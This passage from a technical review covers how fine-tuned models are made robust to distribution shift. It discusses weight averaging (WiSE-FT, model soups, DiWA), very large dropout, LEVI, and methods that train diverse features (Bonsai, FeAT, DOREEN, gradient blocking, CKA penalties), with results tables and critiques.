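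Zhang and Bottou call features like these ten "weakly relevant" because each one helps in training only when some of the others are absent. Because of gradient starvation, ordinary training may leave most of them unused.

### Averaging a fine-tuned model with its starting point

One way to keep using pretrained features is to move the model partway back to where it started. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, did this with a method called WiSE-FT. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and then averaged each weight with its pretrained value:

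θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

Here θ₀ is the pretrained model, θ₁ is the fine-tuned one, and α is usually 0.5. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than either original. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on five shifted versions: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which contains images of objects from unusual angles and in unusual places.

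| Model | ImageNet | Five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| New last layer | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| New last layer, averaged with zero-shot | 83.7% | 75.9% |
| Full fine-tuning, averaged with zero-shot | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Full fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the shifted data by almost five points, but the averaged model did better than either of the two models it combined, even on ImageNet.

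When only the last layer differs, averaging the weights is exactly the same as averaging the outputs, because

((1 − α)w₀ + αw₁)·Φ(x) = (1 − α)w₀·Φ(x) + αw₁·Φ(x).

Any gain must then come from the two heads making different mistakes. Wortsman and colleagues found that on most of the shifted datasets, the zero-shot head had a larger gap between its top two scores than the fine-tuned head, so it usually decided the outcome when the heads disagreed. On ImageNet, the fine-tuned head usually decided it. The average therefore tended to follow whichever head was better suited to the data.

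WiSE-FT also makes the choice of training settings less risky. Models fine-tuned with two different learning rates differed in accuracy by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on shifted data, so a developer with only ImageNet data could not have told which rate was better for shifted data. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained weights removed most of this problem.

Later work has tested whether weight averaging still helps in other settings. CLIP's pretraining data may have included images like those in the tests, so *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) applied an unlearning procedure to CLIP before fine-tuning it. WiSE-FT still beat regular fine-tuning on ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averaged early and late fine-tuning checkpoints of language models. This increased the chance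 that at least one of several attempts at a math problem was correct, which suggests that the averaged model kept more varied ways of answering. But in 2026 CLIP experiments by Morelli and colleagues, a simple penalty on changes to the representation worked as well as averaging.

### Why averaging weights can work

Averaging the weights of two networks usually produces one that works badly. For example, in the tiny network f(x) = v·b·x, the weights (v, b) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give f(x) = x, but their average is (0, 0), which gives 0 for every input. Similarly, averaging large networks trained from different random starting weights typically produces a network that is no better than guessing.

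Models that stay close together behave differently. The weights (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1) both give 0.99x, and their average, (1, 1), gives 1.00x. In general, let θ̄ be the average of M models. Near θ̄, the output of model m is approximately

f(x; θₘ) ≈ f(x; θ̄) + ∇f(x; θ̄)·(θₘ − θ̄).

The differences θₘ − θ̄ add up to zero, so the last term disappears when we average over the models. The average of the outputs is then close to the output of the averaged model, and the error shrinks with the square of the distance between the models. Fine-tuning from the same pretrained weights usually keeps the models close enough for this approximation to hold, unless the learning rate is high.

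### Model soups and DiWA

The same reasoning applies to several fine-tuned models. Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings and keep only the best result. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) instead averaged the weights of the resulting models. A uniform soup includes all of them. A greedy soup starts with the model with the highest validation accuracy, tries adding the others in descending order of accuracy, and keeps each one only if the soup's validation accuracy does not fall.

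They fine-tuned a small CLIP model on ImageNet 72 times. The shifts in the table are the same five as before.

| Model | ImageNet | Five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Second-best single model | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Uniform soup | 80.0% | 51.5% |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% |
| All outputs averaged | 81.2% | 50.8% |

The greedy soup used only five of the 72 models and beat the best single model by 0.7 points on ImageNet and almost three points on the shifted data. Gains were smaller with a much larger model, where the greedy soup scored 85.0% on the shifted data and the model with the best validation accuracy scored 84.4%. Gains were also smaller on text tasks and for a model pretrained on a less varied dataset.

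Soups worked better when the models had moved from the starting point in directions that differed more, as they did when trained with different learning rates, data augmentation or random seeds. Models therefore need to differ for averaging to be useful, while staying close enough to be averaged.

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, put this trade-off into a formula. For squared loss, the expected error of an average of M models is

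bias² + variance/M + ((M − 1)/M)·covariance + O(Δ²).

The bias is the error of the average prediction over all possible training runs. The variance measures how much predictions differ between runs. The covariance measures the extent to which two runs make the same errors, and Δ measures how far apart their weights are.

Suppose the variance is 1 and M is 20. If the covariance is 0.9, the variance and covariance terms add up to 0.905, so averaging barely helps. If the covariance is 0.5, they add up to 0.525. Checkpoints from a single run tend to have a high covariance, so Ramé and colleagues' method, DiWA, averages models from separate runs with different settings, all starting from the same pretrained weights and initial head.

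The formula also suggests when averaging will fail, because averaging more models reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. Under simplifying assumptions, Ramé and colleagues show that a new domain mainly increases variance, while a broken correlation mainly increases bias. On Colored MNIST, where every run learns to use color, averaging does not help.

### Spurious features that cancel

Averaging can help with broken correlations if different models rely on different shortcuts. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) starts from the surprising observation that WiSE-FT correctly classified many images that both the zero-shot model and the fine-tuned model got wrong.

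They give an example in which the training images show black dogs on a floor, cows with dotted fur on grass, and brown camels on sand. Two models use the animal's shape, but one also uses the background and the other the fur. The test image shows a brown dog on grass.

| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

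Both models are wrong, but they choose different wrong classes, so the correct class has the highest score after averaging. This could not happen with only two classes, because both models would choose the same wrong class, and so would their average. Averaging could still help with two classes when one model is right by a larger margin than the other is wrong.

Lin and colleagues then analyze a classification problem with three classes. Core features always point to the correct class. Spurious features do so in the training data, but in the test data each one has a probability p of pointing to a class chosen at random. Suppose two models have each learned two core features and three spurious ones, and they share none of these features.

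At p = 1, the three spurious features can point to the three classes in 27 equally likely ways. A single model is wrong if all three point to the same wrong class (2 ways). If two point to one wrong class and the third points to the other (6 ways), the scores tie and the model is wrong half the time. This gives an error of 5/27, or 18.5%. The average of the two models has four core and six spurious features, and counting the same way gives an error of 35/729, or 4.8%.

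For any p, Lin and colleagues give the averaged model's error as 2p⁵/81 + 17p⁶/729, which agrees with this count. Their formula for a single model, p³/9, gives only 11.1% at p = 1 and appears to leave out some of the ties. The averaged model's error is much lower whether or not those ties are included.

The result depends on strong assumptions: all features are equally strong, spurious features fail independently, and the models have unlimited training data with little noise. Both models must also have learned some of the core features. In another of their examples, averaging a good model with one that had learned no core features produced a model worse than the good one.

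MultiColorMNIST, a dataset built to test the theory, pairs each digit with 32 color patches that all predict the label in training. The experiment averaged the outputs of two networks trained from different random weights.

| p | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 78.6% |
| 0.80 | 48.6% | 49.3% | 55.3% |
| 0.90 | 26.0% | 26.6% | 29.3% |

Each network had learned a different subset of the patches. In a version with a single spurious color, both networks learned the same shortcut and averaging helped little, which fits the Colored MNIST result of Ramé and colleagues. The averaged model still relied on the patches, and the accuracies at p = 0.90 show that it failed when most of them were misleading.

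The theory may also explain why averaging weights can beat averaging outputs on shifted data, as the uniform soup did. If both models use a feature, averaging outputs gives it twice the influence of a feature that only one of them uses. Averaging weights gives it four times the influence, because the feature counts double in both the representation and the head. This helps if the shared features are mostly core features and hurts if they are mostly spurious.

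### Balancing the two models

Averaging two models works poorly if one is much more confident than the other. Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuned CLIP was only 37% accurate on ImageNet-A but had an average confidence of over 70%, so its mistakes had too much influence in WiSE-FT. Their remedy, BANG, fine-tunes with less extreme labels and on blends of pairs of images. This raised WiSE-FT's average accuracy on the five shifts from 63.0% to 64.9%, with almost no change on ImageNet.

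Part of that gain could have come from a better fine-tuned model, since the new training also raised that model's average accuracy from 53.8% to 56.6%. But dividing the ordinary fine-tuned model's weights by a constant before averaging worked nearly as well as BANG, so overconfidence seems to have been the main problem.

The best balance also depends on the data. In *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction* (2024), Zhu, Cui and Zhang found that a CLIP ensemble was most accurate on ImageNet at α = 0.5 and on the shifted data at α = 0.3. Using α = 0.3 lowered ImageNet accuracy by 3.6% from its peak, and using α = 0.5 lowered accuracy on the shifted data by 1.6%.

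They therefore chose a different mixture for each image. Their method, VRF, works as follows:

1. Collect the training images that the fine-tuned model classifies correctly and the zero-shot model does not, and save their features.
2. For each test image, measure the distance d from its features to this collection, using a near neighbor.
3. Average the two models' predicted probabilities, giving the fine-tuned model the weight 1/(1 + e^((d − a)/b)).

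The settings a and b come from in-distribution validation data. With a = 1.5 and b = 0.6, the fine-tuned model gets a weight of 0.73 for an image at a distance of 0.9 and 0.46 for one at 1.6. It therefore gets more weight for images that resemble the zero-shot model's known failures.

With a mid-sized CLIP model, VRF scored 82.3% on ImageNet and 61.8% on the shifted data. Averaging the weights with a single α, chosen for ImageNet accuracy, gave 82.5% and 60.6%. But Lin and colleagues list WiSE-FT results of 81.7% and 63.0% for the same model size, so averaging with a single α can still do better on shifted data, with a small loss on ImageNet. VRF also has to run both networks on every image.

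### When the pretrained features are not enough

Averaging with the pretrained model assumes that its features suit the new task. In *LEVI*, Roh, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested cases where those features may not. In one experiment, they used a language model to predict Amazon product ratings from the customer's ID and the product's name and ID. They trained it on old book ratings and tested it on recent ratings of other products, such as watches and toys.

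| Method | Error on other products (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.03 |
| New last layer | 1.76 |
| Full fine-tuning, averaged with pretrained weights | 2.52 |
| Same network trained from scratch | 1.49 |
| LEVI | 1.30 |

Fine-tuning did worse than training from scratch, and averaging the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones did worse still. Roh and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model can inherit shortcuts from pretraining as well as learn new ones from the task's data. If an inherited shortcut relies on a feature that is always 0 in the fine-tuning data, the gradient for that feature's weight is also 0, so fine-tuning cannot remove the shortcut. This is the same mechanism as in feature distortion, but here the unchanged features are the harmful ones.

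LEVI combines the pretrained model with a small network that starts from random weights. At several layers of the pretrained model, a small module predicts the label from that layer's output and the small network's output. Training minimizes the average loss of these predictions. The pretrained model can stay frozen, in which case LEVI trains about 2 million weights and leaves the pretrained model's 60 million unchanged.

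LEVI also had the best out-of-distribution accuracy on low-resolution retinal images, at 75.2%, compared with 74.2% for full fine-tuning and 71.2% for a new last layer. It isn't clear that LEVI always needs both the large model's layers and the small network. On more recent Amazon ratings, using the layers without the small network gave an error of 1.29, slightly lower than LEVI's 1.31. On movie ratings, however, LEVI was clearly better than either part alone.

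### Very large dropout

Zhang and Bottou tried to get the benefit of many features from a single fine-tuning run. Dropout is an old technique that sets randomly chosen features to zero in each training step, so that the network can't depend on any one of them. They applied it to the final representation:

Φ_dropout(x) = (m / (1 − λ)) ⊙ Φ(x).

Here m is a random list of zeros and ones, λ is the probability of a zero, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Dividing by 1 − λ keeps the average value of each feature the same. Typical values of λ are 50% or lower, but Zhang and Bottou used 90%. In a ResNet-50, that keeps about 205 of the 2,048 features in each training step and multiplies them by ten. At test time, the model uses all its features.

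The ten-feature example shows the effect. Suppose the target score is 1 and the loss is the squared error. A head that puts a weight of 1 on one feature outputs 10 in a tenth of the steps and 0 in the rest, for an average loss of 9. A head that puts 0.1 on each of the ten features has an average loss of only 0.9. In general, dropout adds the following penalty to the squared loss:

(λ / (1 − λ)) Σⱼ wⱼ²Φⱼ(x)².

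At λ = 0.9, the factor in front is 9. Like an L2 penalty, this favors spreading the prediction over many features. But it depends on each feature's contribution to the score rather than the size of its weight, so a feature gains no advantage from having a larger scale.

Such a high dropout rate works only if the features already exist. When Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on VLCS, one of the DomainBed datasets, the best dropout rate was about zero, and rates above 50% reduced accuracy both in and out of distribution. They argue that heavy dropout makes it hard for a network to create new features but does not prevent it from using existing ones.

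Fine-tuning on a small dataset mostly does the latter, as the Head2Toe results also suggested. The networks in these experiments have skip connections, which add the output of each block to the output of the blocks before it:

Φ(x) = φ₀(x) + φ₁(x) + φ₂(x) + …

The last layer can therefore use features from many depths, and dropping one entry of Φ removes every block's contribution to that entry.

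Zhang and Bottou tested the method on four DomainBed datasets with two networks pretrained on ImageNet. They chose the learning rate and weight decay using only data from the training domains. The table gives the average accuracy on the domains left out of training.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM (ordinary fine-tuning) | 72.0% | 70.5% |
| Weights averaged within one run | 72.9% | 70.6% |
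| Outputs averaged within one run | 72.9% | 70.5% |
| Weights averaged over six runs | 72.3% | 70.4% |
| Outputs averaged over six runs | 72.5% | 70.5% |
| 90% dropout | 74.0% | 71.4% |

For the ResNet-50, dropout improved on ERM by 1.2 points (PACS) to 2.9 points (Terra Incognita). On all four datasets, even dropout's weaker settings did better than the other methods' stronger settings. For the ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, dropout made no difference on Office Home, a dataset of household objects.

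The comparison may be slightly unfair to averaging over separate runs, because it used only six models. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025), which uses very large dropout as a baseline, combines 18 models for both DiWA and output ensembles.

The exact dropout rate matters less than the method's name suggests. The ResNet-50 averaged 73.3% over the four datasets with 50% dropout, an ordinary rate, and 73.5% with 95% dropout. Using 50% dropout gave about two-thirds of the gain from using 95%.

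Dropout also doesn't seem to fully replace averaging. Averaging outputs over six runs raised accuracy by 0.5 points without dropout and by 0.6 points with it, to 74.6%. Zhang and Bottou call the added gain small and conclude that dropout is the leading factor. But if both methods worked only by making the model use the same otherwise unused features, averaging should have helped less with dropout than without it.

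Where dropout is applied also matters. *Dropout Prompt Learning* (Chen, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) adapted CLIP by training a few added input vectors, called prompts, while randomly dropping tokens, the pieces of image and text that CLIP processes. Each model's score combined its accuracy on the classes it had trained on with its accuracy on new ones. Dropping 30% of tokens at random lowered this score from 79.4% to 78.7%, and dropping 50% lowered it to 77.8%. Dropping important tokens less often than unimportant ones raised it to 81.2%. One token can carry information that no other token has, whereas the final representation of a large network contains many overlapping features.

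### How much depends on pretraining?

If dropout only brings existing features into use, it should help more when pretraining has produced more of them. Zhang and Bottou compared two ResNet-50s pretrained on the same ImageNet photographs. One was pretrained with a simple recipe from 2016. The other, which they also used for the results above, was pretrained on many altered versions of each image, with changed colors, erased patches and pieces of other images pasted in.

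| Pretraining | ERM | 90% dropout | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recipe | 70.0% | 70.6% | 0.6 |
| Many altered images | 72.0% | 74.0% | 2.0 |

Better pretraining raised accuracy by two points without any change to fine-tuning. The better-pretrained network without dropout also outperformed the plainly pretrained network with dropout, so a developer who can choose between pretrained models may gain more from that choice than from the fine-tuning method.

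The larger gain in the second row fits the idea that dropout exploits a richer representation. However, Zhang and Bottou inferred from the training recipe that this representation was richer, without measuring how many useful features either network had. Two networks are also too few to establish a trend.

They expect the method to be even more useful for today's large pretrained models, which learn from far more data. The ViT-L/16 gained only 0.9 points from dropout, although it has about twelve times as many parameters as the ResNet-50. But both networks learned from ImageNet, so the experiment does not show whether the method helps more when the pretraining data are much broader.

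## Can a network be trained on purpose to learn more diverse features?

Weight averaging and very large dropout mainly help a model use features that its networks have already learned. The simplest way to get more features is to train several networks with different random seeds, but the features each one learns then depend on chance. Since 2022, researchers have looked for training methods that get a network to learn features an earlier one missed.

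A method for training networks to learn more diverse features needs a way to tell whether a new network has learned something different from an earlier one. It can check the examples that the earlier network got wrong, or compare the two networks' weights, representations or predictions. None of these comparisons has worked in every setting.

### Bonsai: make the known features useless and train again

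Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, introduced a method called Bonsai, after the trees that growers keep small by constant trimming. It has six steps:

1. Train a network by ERM, and stop before it overfits.
2. Split the training set into the examples that this network classifies correctly and the ones it gets wrong.
3. Train a new network from random weights to minimize the loss of whichever group currently has the higher loss.
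4. To look for more features, split the training set again by the new network's predictions, add the two new groups to the list, and repeat step 3.
5. Train a final network with one shared representation and a separate head for each earlier network. Each head learns to reproduce its network's predictions.
6. Freeze the shared representation and fit a new head for the task.

Colored MNIST shows why step 3 finds a new feature. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The digit agrees with the recorded label in 75% of training images, while color agrees with it in 85% on average. If the first network uses only color, then color predicts the label correctly for every image in one group and for none in the other. A network that uses only color therefore can't get its worst-group loss below 0.693, the same as guessing. A network that uses the digit can reach 0.562, because the digit agrees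 with the label 75% of the time in both groups.

The general argument uses the minimax theorem. Let Cᵢ(Φ, w) be the average loss on group i with the old features Φ and head w. For a convex loss,

max over λ of min over w of Σᵢ λᵢCᵢ(Φ, w) = min over w of max over i of Cᵢ(Φ, w),

where the weights λᵢ are not negative and add up to 1. The left side is the best loss the old features can reach when the data are reweighted to make them as useless as possible. The right side is their best worst-group loss. If a new network gets its worst-group loss below this value, it must have useful features that Φ lacks. The theorem does not say whether those features are core or spurious.

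Zhang and colleagues used Colored MNIST to test six training methods designed for distribution shift, most of which compare several training environments. The table shows accuracy on test data where color matches the label only 10% of the time.

| Starting point | Six methods for distribution shift | ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 43.9% to 54.0% | 27.3% |
| Network trained by ERM | 50.7% to 69.3% | 27.3% |
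| Bonsai | 66.5% to 70.3% | 43.4% |
| Bonsai, representation frozen | 68.4% to 70.4% | 35.6% |

A network trained without color scored 72.1%, so the six methods came close to the best possible result with Bonsai's features. An ERM head on the same frozen features scored 35.6%, because color still predicts the training labels better than the digit does. Rich features therefore aren't enough if training the head still favors the shortcut. The researchers used test data to choose the settings for all of these methods.

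Skipping steps 4 and 5 and using the second network alone would work only if the easiest feature is spurious. Some existing methods aim for the second-easiest feature and have the same limitation. When the digit was made more reliable than color, the accuracy of one such method fell from 70.9% to 51.0%. The six methods scored 71.9% to 84.0% with Bonsai's frozen features.

On Camelyon17, the tumor benchmark, the first network scored 66.6% at the new hospital and the second scored 73.2%. Combining their features and fitting a new head raised accuracy to 78.2%, so both networks seem to have contributed useful features. A third network scored 61.8%, and including it lowered the combined result to 72.9%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the third network's weaker features and to the need to fit more features into a final representation of the same size.

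### Feature Augmented Training

In *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) first studied what ERM learns in a two-layer image network. In their data model, the core feature disagrees with the label with probability α, and the spurious feature does so with probabilities β₁ and β₂ in two training environments. They proved, for a simplified network with linear units, that ERM learns both features. If α is larger than the average of β₁ and β₂, the spurious feature grows faster than the core feature at every step. Colored MNIST meets this condition, with α = 0.25 and an average β of 0.15.

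They also analyzed IRMv1, a penalty meant to make a network rely on features that work equally well in every environment. A strong penalty from the start prevents the network from learning either feature. If the penalty is applied after enough ERM training, it strengthens the core feature and weakens the spurious one. But if ERM has barely learned the core feature, the penalty weakens that feature further. This fits the poor results from random weights in the table above.

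Their own method, Feature Augmented Training (FeAT), adds features to one network over several rounds instead of training a new network each time. In round k, it gives the network a new head wₖ and minimizes

max over i of L(Aᵢ; wₖ, Φ) + λ Σⱼ L(Rⱼ; wⱼ, Φ).

The sets Aᵢ are the whole training set and the examples the network got wrong in each earlier round. The first term uses them to push the network toward new features. The sets Rⱼ are the examples the network got right in each earlier round, and the second term keeps the features that the old heads wⱼ use to classify them. At the end, FeAT averages all the heads. To save memory, the version in the experiments keeps only the latest sets and head.

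On Colored MNIST, the accuracies after each round show when to stop:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 85.1% | 71.9% | 84.9% |
| Accuracy on examples to retain | | 88.1% | 43.8% |
| Test accuracy | 11.1% | 70.6% | 10.1% |

Training accuracy matches the reliability of color in round 1 and is close to the reliability of the digit in round 2. In round 3, the network seems to have returned to color and lost what it learned in round 2. A developer could detect this without test data, because accuracy on the examples to retain fell by half.

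Chen and colleagues also tested FeAT on real datasets from the WILDS benchmark. The table compares FeAT with ERM, both after final training by ERM and after fitting a DFR head on data where the spurious correlation does not hold. The measures are average accuracy for Camelyon17, worst-group accuracy for CivilComments, worst-region accuracy for FMoW and a species-balanced score for iWildCam.

| Dataset | ERM only | FeAT, then ERM | ERM features, DFR head | FeAT features, DFR head |
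|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 74.3 | 77.8 | 95.1 | 95.3 |
| CivilComments | 55.5 | 68.1 | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| FMoW | 33.6 | 33.1 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| iWildCam | 28.2 | 28.5 | 23.2 | 23.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that FeAT consistently learns better core features, but the last two columns give only weak support for this. On CivilComments, FeAT's lead of almost 13 points disappeared once both networks had a DFR head. The ERM network had apparently learned the core features about as well, but its original head used them poorly.

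Bonsai also did worse in this comparison than in the original paper. After final training with ERM, it scored 74.0% on Camelyon17, no better than ERM alone. Not counting Bonsai's final combining round, Chen and colleagues gave all the methods the same number of training steps, which may explain part of the difference.

### When there are no mistakes to learn from

Bonsai and FeAT both use the first network's mistakes to find new features, so they cannot find any if a shortcut predicts every label correctly. Zhang and colleagues argue that a network with no errors on the training and validation sets is already a solution. But a network that uses only the digits in MNIST-CIFAR makes almost no errors on either set.

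Leng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification*, proved that FeAT reduces to ERM when the first network makes no mistakes on the training set. The set of mistakes is then empty and the set to retain is the whole training set, so the objective is 1 + λ times the ERM loss.

They propose to reward diversity directly. To measure it, they use the Vendi Score, which is roughly the number of distinct features in a representation. For n features, let K be the matrix of similarities between them, with ones on the diagonal, and let μ₁ to μₙ be the eigenvalues of K/n. The score is

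VS = exp(−Σᵢ μᵢ log μᵢ).

Four identical features give eigenvalues of 1, 0, 0 and 0, for a score of 1. Four features with no similarity to one another give four eigenvalues of ¼, for a score of 4. Two pairs of duplicates give a score of 2.

On Colored MNIST, features from Bonsai and FeAT had higher Vendi Scores than features from ERM and gave better accuracy under shift. During ERM training, diversity and accuracy both rose briefly and then declined. However, an untrained network with random weights had a nearly maximal Vendi Score, so diversity is only useful among features that also predict the label.

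DOREEN, a method by Leng and colleagues, trains several networks at once and joins their features. Each network has its own ERM loss, plus a penalty for features that resemble others in the same network or in another one. The supplement to *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification* derives how strong the penalty must be in a simplified model where the penalty counts exact duplicates. Suppose the first network has reached a loss of ℓ, and call a feature informative if it can reach a loss of at most δ alone. If the second network repeats one of the first network's features, its total loss is at least ℓ + α, where α is the penalty. A new informative feature can reach a loss of at most δ, so it gives the second network a lower total loss if α is larger than δ − ℓ.

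The next table compares features from different methods on three versions of Colored MNIST. In each case, the researchers fitted the final classifier with V-REx, which penalizes differences in loss between training environments. DOREEN, the two random networks combined, and the single network with a diversity penalty all have the same total number of features.

| Features | Color more reliable | Digit more reliable | Color always matches |
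|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.0% | 81.2% | |
| Bonsai | 70.3% | 82.6% | could not run |
| FeAT | 70.8% | 84.7% | |
| Two random networks | 65.4% | 82.5% | 51.5% |
| One network with a diversity penalty | 68.8% | 85.1% | 55.3% |
| DOREEN | 69.6% | 85.8% | 56.7% |

DOREEN beat two random networks on all three versions, so the penalty helped beyond the effect of the extra size. A penalty inside a single network also produced most of the gain. FeAT and Bonsai were slightly better when color was more reliable but still made mistakes.

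DOREEN's result is weak in the last column, which tests the case that motivated it. Guessing gives 50%, and a classifier that read every digit correctly would score 90%. DOREEN reached 56.7%, even though the researchers fitted the classifiers with data from the test distribution. Its penalty made the features more diverse but did not produce a good digit classifier.

### Blocking the directions an earlier network used

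Yunis attacked the perfect shortcut in MNIST-CIFAR, where either the digit or the photograph identifies the class. Instead of looking for mistakes, the method blocks the directions that mattered most in the weights of earlier networks:

1. Train a network and factor each weight matrix into its singular value decomposition, W = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. The matrix responds most strongly to the input directions vᵢ with the largest σᵢ.
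2. Save the top three directions for each matrix, and add them as columns to a matrix V.
3. Train a new network on the same data. At every step, replace each gradient G with G(I − VVᵀ), and project the weights in the same way.
4. Repeat, adding three more directions each time.

For example, if v = (1, 0) is blocked, a gradient of (3, 2) becomes (0, 2), and the new network cannot respond to the first coordinate.

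Yunis ran up to 50 rounds with a small four-layer network. In the first rounds, swapping the digits for those of the other class raised the error to nearly 100%, while swapping the photographs had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the photographs raised the error above 60%, so those networks relied on the photographs. The first network's two strongest input directions looked like digit detectors. Later networks responded to finer and finer curves, and eventually to patterns in the photographs.

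Two alternatives failed to make the networks use the photographs. The first treated each gradient as a single long vector and made it orthogonal to the earlier directions, but a large network can satisfy this constraint without learning anything new. The second was Muon, an optimizer that gives relatively more weight to weaker directions.

The networks did not learn to recognize cars and trucks well. Their error on ordinary validation images rose as they relied more on photographs. A linear classifier using the middle layers of five networks told cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy for early rounds and 69.3% for late ones, but the late result had a standard deviation of 3.9 points.

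### Penalizing similar representations

The blocking method barely helped on a larger problem. Yunis trained ResNet-18s on small ImageNet images, concatenated the features of ten networks as Zhang and Bottou did, and fitted a new head for CIFAR-100.

| Features | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1% |
| Ten networks with different random seeds | 29.8% |
| Ten networks with blocked directions | 30.4% |
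| Ten networks with a similarity penalty | 35.7% |

This is probably because different weights can compute the same features. Suppose a layer uses weights (1, 0) to extract a feature from its first input. If the layer below moves that feature to the second input, weights (0, 1) extract the same feature. The two weight vectors are orthogonal, but the network computes the same thing. The first layer's inputs are fixed pixels that can't be rearranged this way, which may be why blocking worked better on MNIST-CIFAR.

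To check for this, Yunis compared the representations with linear CKA, the similarity score from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Let X and Y hold two networks' features for the same images, with one row per image, one column per feature, and every column centered at zero. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An equivalent form, given in *RL's Razor* (2025), starts from the matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which record how similar each network makes every pair of images. CKA therefore compares how two networks arrange the images, and reordering the features does not change it.

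Networks with blocked directions were about as similar by this measure as networks with different seeds. Yunis then made CKA part of the training loss. For each batch, the method picks one earlier network at random and minimizes

task loss + γ · (average CKA with that network over selected layers).

This gave the 35.7% in the table, almost six points more than different seeds alone. The ten networks together have about 110 million parameters, compared with 181 million for the wide one. Yunis tried many values of γ and several choices of layers and reports the best result, but the gain seems too large to come from this selection alone.

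A bigger limitation is that the networks were trained on only ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They probably learned few features, so a diversity penalty could help them much more than it would help networks trained on all of ImageNet.

### Why the penalty failed for language models

Yunis next trained small Transformers on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia, which has similar vocabulary but different topics. Each ensemble averaged the predictions of six models. The table shows cross-entropy loss on Wikipedia (lower is better).

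| How the six models differ | Loss on Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Random seed only | 7.68 |
| CKA penalty, five versions | 7.69 to 7.72 |
| Reward for different predictions, three versions | 7.66 to 7.69 |
| More weight on tokens an earlier model got wrong, two versions | 7.65 to 7.66 |
| More weight on tokens an earlier model was unsure about, two versions | 7.65 |

None of the diversity methods clearly beat random seeds. The largest gain was 0.03, and results varied by 0.01 to 0.05 between runs. Weighting the models' predictions by their confidence or their disagreement with the ensemble didn't help either. On Wikipedia, random ensembles still beat a single model three times as wide, but they were slightly worse on the original stories. The advantage of joining separately trained networks therefore seems to extend to language, at least at this small scale.

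The test may also be too hard to reveal small differences. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 7.68 is equivalent to guessing at random among about 2,200 tokens. Models with a loss this high have learned little that applies to Wikipedia.

To find out why the CKA penalty failed, Yunis measured CKA between the models' gradients for the prediction task. In the image experiments, the penalty made both the representations and the gradients less similar. In the language models, it made only the representations less similar, and the gradients stayed as similar as those of models with different seeds. Yunis concludes that the language models satisfied the penalty while still making much the same predictions.

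The formula for CKA shows how this can happen. Take 100 uncorrelated features of equal variance, and let a second network have the same features with one of them multiplied by 100. The next layer can divide that feature by 100 again, so the predictions are identical. But CKA is now

(99 + 100²) / (√100 · √(99 + 100⁴)) ≈ 0.10.

If the gradients for these features are also uncorrelated and start out equally large, their CKA stays above 0.99. Yunis did not identify which change occurred in the language models, but this example produces the same pattern.

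Yunis suggests that the difference between images and language comes from spare capacity. A network that separates ten classes can represent the images in many different ways. Predicting the next word uses much more of a model's capacity, so it may be easier to change how the representation looks than to learn a different way of predicting.

### Weights, representations or outputs?

Differences in weights are a poor measure of diversity, because reordering a network's units changes the weights without changing the function. Comparing representations with CKA solves that problem, but *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) notes that some linear changes to a representation still affect CKA. A linear head can undo many of the changes that lower the CKA score.

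CKA can also miss a real difference. Suppose one network has the features a and 0.1b, and another has a and 0.1c, where a, b and c are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Their CKA is 0.9999 because the shared feature dominates. Yet only the first network can solve a new task that depends on b.

Yunis argues for comparing outputs, since two networks that make different predictions must be different functions. But the result depends on which inputs are used. A network that uses only the digits and one that uses only the photographs can make the same predictions on every MNIST-CIFAR training image. They differ only on images whose digit and photograph indicate different classes. Scimeca et al. (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, create such images with a diffusion model, which can combine features in ways that the training data do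 not, and train an ensemble to disagree on them.

A model can also disagree with earlier ones because it has made a new mistake rather than learned a useful new feature. Rewarding different predictions can push a language model away from the right word just because an earlier model already predicted it. Giving more weight to difficult tokens avoids this, but some of those tokens may be impossible to predict.

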